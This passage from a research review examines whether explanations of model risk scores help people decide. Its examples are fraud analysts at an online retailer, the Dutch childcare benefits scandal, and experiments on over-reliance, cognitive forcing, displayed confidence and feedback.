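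LIME's explanations were also repetitive. The model had 111 inputs, but LIME used only 34 of them across all its explanations, compared with 89 for SHAP and 107 for TreeInterpreter. One input appeared in almost 90% of LIME's explanations. A reason that appears under nearly every payment is unlikely to help analysts tell one payment from another.

After each decision, the analysts rated the explanation. They rated LIME significantly lower than the other two methods for helping them decide faster, and they did take longest with it. Their ratings of how well the explanations covered the relevant information did not differ significantly between methods.

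### Counting money as well as mistakes

Amarasinghe and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, ran a new experiment with the same three analysts. They restored the actual fraud rate of 15%, let analysts pass a payment to a senior colleague, and collected 500 decisions for each version of the screen. One placebo version listed randomly chosen model inputs, and the other listed irrelevant details, such as the last two digits of the customer's internet address.

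The researchers mainly measured percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions. They valued an honest $100 payment at $400 because they expected the customer to spend another $300 in later years. Using the costs given earlier, approving a fraudulent $100 payment loses $300 and declining an honest $100 payment loses $80.

Suppose an analyst reviews 100 payments of $100 each, of which 15 are fraudulent. Perfect decisions would earn 85 × $400, or $34,000. If she misses eight frauds and declines ten honest payments, she loses $2,400 on the frauds and $800 on the honest payments. Her percent dollar regret is 3,200 / 34,000, or 9.4%. Approving everything would give a regret of 13.2%, and declining everything would give 20%.

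| What analysts saw | Percent dollar regret | Average time | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Passed to a senior colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 9.5 | 79 seconds | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9 | 51 seconds | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7 | 67 seconds | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0 | 66 seconds | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6 | 58 seconds | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% |
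| With random inputs | 9.0 | 56 seconds | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant details | 9.7 | 62 seconds | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% |

Analysts were more accurate with LIME than with any other version but lost the most money, so the choice of measure matters. They declined fewer honest payments than with the score alone but missed more frauds, and missed frauds cost far more than declined honest payments. Approving every payment would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were with any version, but in the example above it would have lost more money than they did with any version.

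None of the differences in money lost was statistically significant, including the small improvement from the score, and this held when the researchers varied the costs they had assumed. The experiment found no evidence that explanations save money, but its estimates are too imprecise to rule out a gain or loss large enough to matter to the retailer. On the figures in the example, the gap between LIME and the score alone would be worth about $9 for every $100 payment reviewed.

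The evidence on speed is stronger. Reviews took 16 seconds longer with TreeSHAP than with the score alone, and 14 seconds longer with TreeInterpreter. Both differences were statistically significant. TreeSHAP would add more than four hours of work for every 1,000 payments reviewed.

Those times include an assumed ten minutes for every payment passed to a senior colleague. Without those ten minutes, the score alone would save about 6 seconds per payment instead of 28, because most of the saving came from passing on fewer payments. TreeSHAP would add about 10 seconds to each review and random inputs about 11, so analysts seem to have spent about as long reading meaningless reasons as real ones.

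### Greater confidence without better decisions

Explanations looked much better in the analysts' ratings than in their decisions. The analysts were sure of 12% of their decisions with the data alone, 24% with the score alone, 27% with TreeSHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME, though the difference between TreeSHAP and the score alone was not statistically significant. They also rated the information as high quality in 68% of cases with LIME, compared with 54% with the score alone.

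LIME ranked highest on confidence in 2022, although the same analysts had rated it least helpful for speed in 2021. The questions differed, but a firm that chose its explanation method by asking analysts could have drawn opposite conclusions about LIME from the two experiments.

The comparison with placebo explanations, which gave random or irrelevant reasons, provides little evidence that the content of the real explanations helped analysts. Their decisions lost about as much money with real reasons as with placebo ones, even though they noticed that the placebo reasons were poor and rated the information on those screens far lower than on any other.

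Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the model picks up the same signals as the analysts, so its score and reasons add little new information for them. That would also help explain why Lu's loan evaluators benefited from explanations and these analysts did not. The loan algorithm was very accurate, so a strange reason could warn an evaluator of a rare mistake. In the retailer's review band, the model is not confident either way, so there are no confident mistakes for a strange reason to reveal.

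### Why the results for the score differ

In 2021, the analysts did worse with the score on both frauds and honest payments, so the artificial fraud rate does not fully explain why the score seemed harmful. Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that accuracy means something different in a sample that is half fraudulent. But if we apply the 2021 analysts' rates of catching frauds and declining honest payments to a sample with 15% fraud, accuracy is still lower with the score, at about 72% compared with about 77% with the data alone.

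The researchers also suggest that the analysts judged the artificial sample badly because they expected the usual, lower rate of fraud. This could explain their low overall accuracy, but it is a less convincing explanation for why accuracy fell when they saw the score, since the mix of payments hadn't changed. A mid-range score might have reassured them about some frauds, but reassurance wouldn't lead them to decline more honest payments.

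Chance could well be the explanation, because the 2021 comparison involved only 200 decisions on each side. The option to pass on difficult payments may also have changed which ones the analysts decided themselves. Several features of the experiment changed at once, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The 2022 result deserves more weight because it comes from more decisions and a realistic mix of payments.

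### Limits of the retailer experiments

The only three analysts available for this work made all the decisions in both experiments, and other analysts might use explanations differently. In interviews after the 2022 experiment, one said that nonsensical explanations were easy to ignore, which made reviews faster. Another read and double-checked every explanation. At least some analysts seem to have checked the listed details more carefully than they would at work, so the experiment may overstate how much explanations slow people down.

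The order of the versions is a further problem, because analysts always saw the data alone first, then the score, then the explanations, with the placebo versions last. In 2022, they approved 72% of payments with the data alone, 81% with the score, 82% to 85% with real explanations and about 86% with the placebos. They caught a smaller share of frauds with every kind of explanation than with the score alone. The explanations may have made them more lenient, but they may also have got used to approving payments as the experiment went on. Each version contained only about 75 frauds, so the shares caught are also uncertain.

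Amarasinghe and colleagues counted every payment passed to a senior colleague as a correct decision. This favours versions in which analysts passed on more payments, especially the version that showed only the data. Analysts also received no feedback during the experiment. At work they learn about some of their mistakes and might discover which reasons are worth checking.

Neither experiment measured over-reliance or under-reliance directly. A score of 560 isn't a recommendation to approve or decline a payment, so the analyst has no advice to follow or reject. The experiments can show whether explanations improve analysts' decisions, but not whether analysts trust the score more when it is reliable.

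### Students checking alerts

In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) showed people only alerts, cases where a model had predicted a positive result, and asked them to judge whether each prediction was correct. Fraud detection was one of the intended uses, and van Ipenburg worked at the Dutch bank Rabobank. However, the 159 participants were mostly students, and the alerts concerned people's incomes and school grades.

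In the income experiment, 102 undergraduates saw people whom the model expected to earn more than $50,000 a year and judged whether each prediction was right. They judged ten cases with the model's confidence score, then the same cases again with a SHAP chart added. Accuracy was 59% before the chart and 61% after. The researchers also tested whether the two figures were equivalent and concluded that any difference was smaller than 5 percentage points, which is stronger evidence than simply failing to find a difference. But people may be reluctant to change an answer they have just given, which would make any explanation look less effective.

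The grades experiment avoided that problem by showing each person a case only once, with or without SHAP. Its 57 participants, mainly graduate and doctoral students, again did not judge alerts significantly better with explanations, although they did reason differently. In one case, 11 of the 29 people who saw the SHAP chart mentioned the pupil's absences, compared with 2 of the 20 who didn't see it. The chart drew attention to a detail that others had overlooked, as supporters of explanations expect.

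Groups in the income experiment also wrote about how they had judged the cases. When a reason in the chart seemed wrong, some mentally adjusted the model's confidence score up or down. The groups cited this score as evidence more often than anything except the case data, which concerned Weerts and colleagues because such scores are often badly calibrated. Someone who adjusts a badly calibrated score because a reason seems wrong may still end up with the wrong probability.

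### The Dutch childcare benefits case

Dutch officials reviewed people with high risk scores without seeing the reasons for the scores. The tax authority pays childcare benefits to about 583,000 households in advance and checks the claims later. From 2013, it used a risk classification model to find applications that were likely to be incorrect.

According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), developers built the model from past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. The model scored each application by adding up points for several dozen risk factors. The system automatically approved applications with low scores and sent those with the highest scores to an official, who could label the applicant a fraudster. Amnesty International, citing the Dutch data protection authority, reports that the official received no information about why the score was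 high.

One factor was Dutch citizenship, and applicants without it received higher scores. In July 2020, the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory in its report *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The tax authority had told the regulator in 2017 that it did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In 2019, the director of its benefits department said this was incorrect or incomplete. The government argued to Amnesty International that taking citizenship into account did not make nationality a risk factor, but Amnesty rejected this distinction.

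The authority could demand back all the benefits a family had received, often tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature or a late payment towards childcare costs. When parents asked what was wrong with their application, officials often wouldn't tell them. The authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers of fraud, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

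Showing officials a score without reasons probably made their reviews worse in two ways. First, the model estimated the chance that an application was incorrect, not the chance of fraud. Officials who saw only a high score could easily have missed that difference and searched the whole file for anything wrong, and the rules were so strict that a trivial error was enough to act on. Second, officials couldn't see when citizenship had added to the score, so they couldn't object.

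Technical difficulty is a poor excuse for withholding the reasons for a score. Amnesty International calls the model a black box because its workings were hidden from users, and part of it changed automatically as it processed new data. But the same account says the score was a sum of points. If so, the software could have listed the factors that contributed most, as a lender does with a scorecard.

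It is less certain that officials would have acted on those reasons. In Chan's loan experiment, some people moved towards equal treatment when they saw that race and gender had raised a borrower's predicted risk, but most did not. Dutch officials also used nationality on their own initiative. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Officials who considered nationality a reasonable ground for suspicion might have thought it confirmed a high score.

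We can't tell from this case how much harm the missing reasons caused, because no comparable group of officials saw reasons. Amnesty International itself does not attribute all the harm to the model. Strict repayment rules would have ruined some families even if officials had seen reasons, and the tax authority was under pressure to recover enough money to pay for its fraud checks. Reasons would have been most useful to the parents, who could have supplied a missing document or corrected a mistake if they had known about it.

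An explanation for the official would also have come too late to prevent the first harm, because the authority suspended payments as soon as the model selected someone. Dutch regulators are still examining this kind of selection. In *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), the data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, urged the tax authority to plan a check of its automated selection tools against Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions.

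## Why people follow or reject an explained score, and what improves their judgment

Explanations often lead people to follow a model more, whether or not it is right. Researchers have proposed several causes, and the right remedy depends on which one is responsible. A quicker way to check the model might help people who skip checking because it takes too long, but better explanations won't help people who treat any explanation as proof that the model is competent. The experiments that best separate the causes mostly used simple tasks with known answers and people recruited online, so that researchers could change one thing at a time.

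### An explanation as a sign of competence

People may judge a model by whether it gives reasons and pay little attention to what the reasons are. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that evaluating every explanation takes effort, so people form a general impression of the AI's competence and rely on that. In their experiment on choosing healthier ingredients, people who said they trusted the AI more also followed more of its wrong suggestions, but not significantly more of its right ones. This fits their argument, but people may have reported more trust afterwards because they had followed the AI.

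A cleaner test of whether the mere presence of an explanation persuades people is to give them one that is hard to use. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked people which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. One group also saw the AI's route as a long written list of turns. This group accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people who saw no explanation, which suggests that the presence of an explanation alone did not persuade them.

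The researchers avoided features known to raise trust, and participants saw the AI make mistakes during practice, so a lender's polished chart might impress its users more. The fraud analysts who saw random explanations noticed that they were poor, which suggests that experienced staff pay some attention to content.

### An illusion of understanding

People might also follow a model because they feel they understand it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments where 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone in an experiment saw nearly the same model estimate for each apartment. Some saw only that estimate, and others also saw the formula behind it, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The formula used either two or eight details of the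 apartment.

In the first experiment, people who saw the two-detail formula were better at predicting the price the model would give, so their understanding was partly real. They were also slightly more confident in the model than people given a hidden eight-detail model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but their own estimates were no closer to the model's. When the researchers repeated the experiment with lower prices, the difference in confidence was no longer statistically significant. This is weak evidence that people rely on a model because they feel they understand it.

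### Comparing the reasons with one's own view

A person who checks only whether the model agrees with her will miss errors that she and the model share. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced players in a trivia tournament where each team had two AI teammates. On some questions, the human players agreed on an answer, saw each AI's answer, confidence and reasons, and then gave a final answer. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other had the right one, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time.

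Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, but some of it was reasonable, because agreement from a second source is evidence and the players couldn't know which AI was right. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. But they also trusted explanations because of surface features, such as quotations, that did not predict a correct answer.

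### Information overload

The apartment experiments included a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who saw only the estimate, even though the formula showed where the mistake came from.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the figures had distracted people from the odd layout. In their fourth experiment, they showed half the participants a message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who didn't get the message, those who saw the formula stayed closer to the bad estimate, as before. The message essentially eliminated the gap between the two displays and improved estimates overall.

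This is good evidence that the formula drew attention away from the apartment. The amount of information is less clearly to blame. If it were, an eight-detail formula should have done more harm than a two-detail one, but the number of details had no strong effect on whether people caught the mistakes. A short SHAP chart could therefore be distracting too.

### The effort of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues propose that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the effort of deciding alone and the risk of simply following it. They tested this in five studies with 731 people. The AI suggested an exit from a maze, and the main version of the explanation highlighted its route. If the suggested exit was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced the route could see the error.

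The highlighted route reduced over-reliance on the largest mazes, where solving the puzzle alone took much more work, but did not measurably reduce it on small and medium ones. With the written list of turns, people had to trace the route themselves, and they over-relied more than with the highlighted route. In a small follow-up, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit.

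People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned 50 cents rather than one cent. This suggests that over-reliance is partly a choice that better incentives or easier checks can change, and not just a fixed habit of thought.

In simplified form, a check is worth making when its cost is lower than

chance the advice is wrong × chance the check reveals it × loss avoided

Suppose a fraud analyst is about to approve a $100 payment that has a 15% chance of being fraudulent, and approving a fraud costs $300. A check that exposes half of all frauds and never flags an honest payment is worth 0.15 × 0.5 × $300, or $22.50. A check that exposes only one fraud in 50 is worth 90 cents. An explanation therefore helps when it makes a wrong answer easy to detect, which it can't do if good and bad scores come with equally plausible reasons.

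### Why risk scores are harder to check

People can't confirm a 34% chance of default from a SHAP chart the way they can largely confirm a maze's exit by following a highlighted route. The chart shows only which inputs moved the score, and the outcome is still unknown.

The effort-of-checking account implies that explanations of risk scores can help people easily spot only faults that are visible at the time. These include a wrong entry, a fact the model lacks, and a reason that should not count, such as citizenship.

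The lending results are consistent with this account, since explanations helped evaluators who had a full file but mostly did not help online participants. But those experiments did not measure how much effort checking took, so they support the account only indirectly. Checking a written rationale claim by claim has a similar limit, since it makes the text easier to check but not the risk itself.

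Afroogh and colleagues argue that qualified experts should test an AI's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes instead of trying to explain them. For a risk score, that means comparing many past scores with what happened. The comparison would reveal inflated probabilities, which an explanation can't, but it would not reveal a mistyped entry in the current case.

### What people and AI achieve together

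*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than the better of the people or the AI working alone (g = −0.23). This loss was slightly larger for decisions between fixed options (g = −0.27).

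The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments that used the same design and equally accurate AI on different tasks illustrates this:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
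|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, a hospital or lender should worry most where the score is much more accurate than its staff, because the staff are then least able to spot the score's errors.

Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to these results, and the researchers suggest that the field pay less attention to both. This is strong evidence against the general claim that adding an explanation improves joint performance, but it doesn't rule out a benefit in particular settings. The experiments also differed in their tasks and participants, and an average effect near zero could combine explanations that made errors obvious with others that only made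 the AI more persuasive. The analysis also measured overall performance, not how often people followed right and wrong advice.

### Making people think first

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* divides remedies for over-reliance into those that make people weigh the evidence themselves and those that teach them how reliable the system is. Cognitive forcing, the best-known remedy of the first kind, interrupts a quick decision so that the person has to think, as a checklist or a diagnostic pause does in medicine.

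Buçinca and colleagues tested three forcing designs with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate to remove and chose a substitute. A simulated AI named the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Those given a forcing design had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the suggestion. Results for the three designs did not differ significantly, so the table combines them. It covers only the choice of which ingredient to remove, and its last row is calculated from the published averages.

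| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Forced to think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Forcing people to think reduced over-reliance but apparently increased under-reliance, so overall accuracy barely changed. When the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people who worked without it. A lender might accept this trade-off if following a wrong score costs much more than rejecting a right one.

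The evidence is mixed for the abstract's claim that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but the differences in trust, preference and perceived difficulty were not statistically significant. The effect on review time is clearer. Analysts at the online retailer took about 50 seconds per payment when they could see the score, so a 30-second wait would lengthen each review by more than half.

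Later experiments give only limited support. In the loan study by He and colleagues, prompting people to compare the AI's reasons with their own made little difference to over-reliance. In the skin-disease study by Xu and colleagues, diagnosing first made some doctors defer less to the AI but did not make them more accurate. In the apartment experiments, people who could see the formula no longer did worse than others on the unusual apartments when everyone gave an estimate before seeing the model.

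Making a judgment before seeing the AI's advice can also lead people to reject good advice. In Gor and colleagues' study, all the trivia teams answered before seeing the AI's suggestions, and they missed helpful corrections more often than they gave up right answers for wrong ones (3.9% compared with 1.7%). On a ward, judging first may not be practical because the deterioration score is already on the screen.

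### Displayed uncertainty

*To Trust or to Think* included a version that showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure, but people did no better with it than with the explanation alone. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several ways to support decisions and found that showing the AI's confidence significantly improved people's ability to follow the AI when it was right and reject it when it was wrong, while written explanations did not.

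The difference may depend on whether the confidence figure is informative. In the trivia tournament, when people and AI disagreed, the more confident side was right only slightly more often than a coin flip would be. One AI was 93% confident that the element midway between boron and fluorine is carbon, while the other gave the right answer, nitrogen, with 87% confidence. Showing figures like these can make over-reliance worse, as the poorly calibrated confidence figures did in Cau and Spano's loan experiment.

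A risk score expresses uncertainty about the outcome, but it doesn't indicate how far to trust the score itself. That may depend on whether the model's training data included many similar cases. The skin-mark display used by Ventura and colleagues included a separate reliability score, based on how closely each image resembled the training data. All participants saw it, so the experiment can't show whether it helped.

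The message about unusual apartments comes closest to a randomized test, and it worked. But the researchers displayed it only in cases where they knew the model was wrong. A real detector would also flag unusual cases that the model had scored correctly, and staff might then reject correct scores. Too many flags would also cause alert fatigue.

### Disclosure of known limits

Telling people about a system's weaknesses takes little time, but it may just lower their trust in everything it produces. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on health chatbots with 500 people. Some saw only a standard disclaimer, while others first read a series of cards about specific risks, some of which also explained how those risks arise.

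The cards lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations but overall did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. That confidence rose among people who knew more about AI and fell among those who least enjoyed effortful thinking. Zhou and colleagues did not measure reliance, so the cards may have reduced over-reliance, increased under-reliance or both.

Ventura and colleagues gave a more concrete warning by showing some participants that rotating or blurring a picture of a skin mark could greatly change the AI's prediction, even though the skin had not changed. These participants differed from those given the least information in how well they calibrated their trust in individual predictions, but only on three of six performance measures. The warning had no reliable effect on general trust in the system. Showing confident or unconfident examples in advance made no significant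 difference either.

The set of cases people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well they calibrated their trust in individual predictions, while the introduction added about 3%. These figures overstate how much people learned from the cases, because the AI was more accurate on some sets than others. Calibration would therefore have varied between sets even if everyone had rated every prediction at 70%. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, and the introduction about 5%.

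### Feedback on past accuracy

People can't learn how reliable a system is if they never find out when it was wrong. Ventura and colleagues did not tell participants which predictions were correct, and calibration did not improve over 15 cases. The trivia players received feedback throughout, and their error rate fell from 28% to 18% over the tournament. Feedback may have helped, but the questions changed from round to round, and no team played without feedback.

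The tournament also shows what people can learn from quick feedback. In another part of the game, an AI could answer for its team unless the players muted it. The AI's recent accuracy was the strongest influence on that decision, and eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have otherwise. But 73% of the muting decisions came later than ideal, often after the AI had lost points for the team. The players were also judging each AI as a whole, which is easier than judging one of its answers.

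Feedback on ordinary cases may not prepare people for unusual ones. In the first apartment experiment, participants saw the true prices of ten apartments during training. They still overvalued the unusual apartments when they had the model's estimates, and they would have done better on the ordinary ones by copying the model.

Feedback on risk scores is slower, and lenders usually never learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid. A hospital could at least report how many of a ward's last 100 alerts were followed by deterioration. Staff could read that figure in seconds, and it would help them decide how much to trust alerts in general, though not which alert to reject.

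### Withholding unreliable predictions

If people can't resist a wrong score, the software could hide scores that are likely to be wrong. The ingredient experiment gives an idea of how reliably the software would have to identify them. When the AI was wrong, people were right 8% of the time with an immediate explanation and 49% without AI, so hiding the suggestion would raise accuracy by 41 percentage points. When the AI was right, hiding it would lower accuracy by 32 points, from 72% to 40%.

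Hiding suggestions would therefore raise overall accuracy only if more than about 44% of the hidden ones were wrong. The AI was wrong 25% of the time, so the hidden suggestions would need to be wrong nearly twice as often as suggestions picked at random. This assumes that people used to having AI would do as well without it as people who never had it.

A further step is to decide in advance which parts of a task the AI will do and which the person will do. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that did this. On average, the person and AI together did slightly better than either alone (g = 0.22), but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a loss.

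Hiding the score from analysts in the review band would slow a payment firm's reviews and raise their cost. The retailer's analysts lost at least as much money without the score as with it.

Hiding a score on a ward carries a further risk, because staff may think a missing alert means the patient is safe when the case was too unusual for the software to score. The screen would have to show that no reliable score is available, and a nurse would still have to assess the patient.
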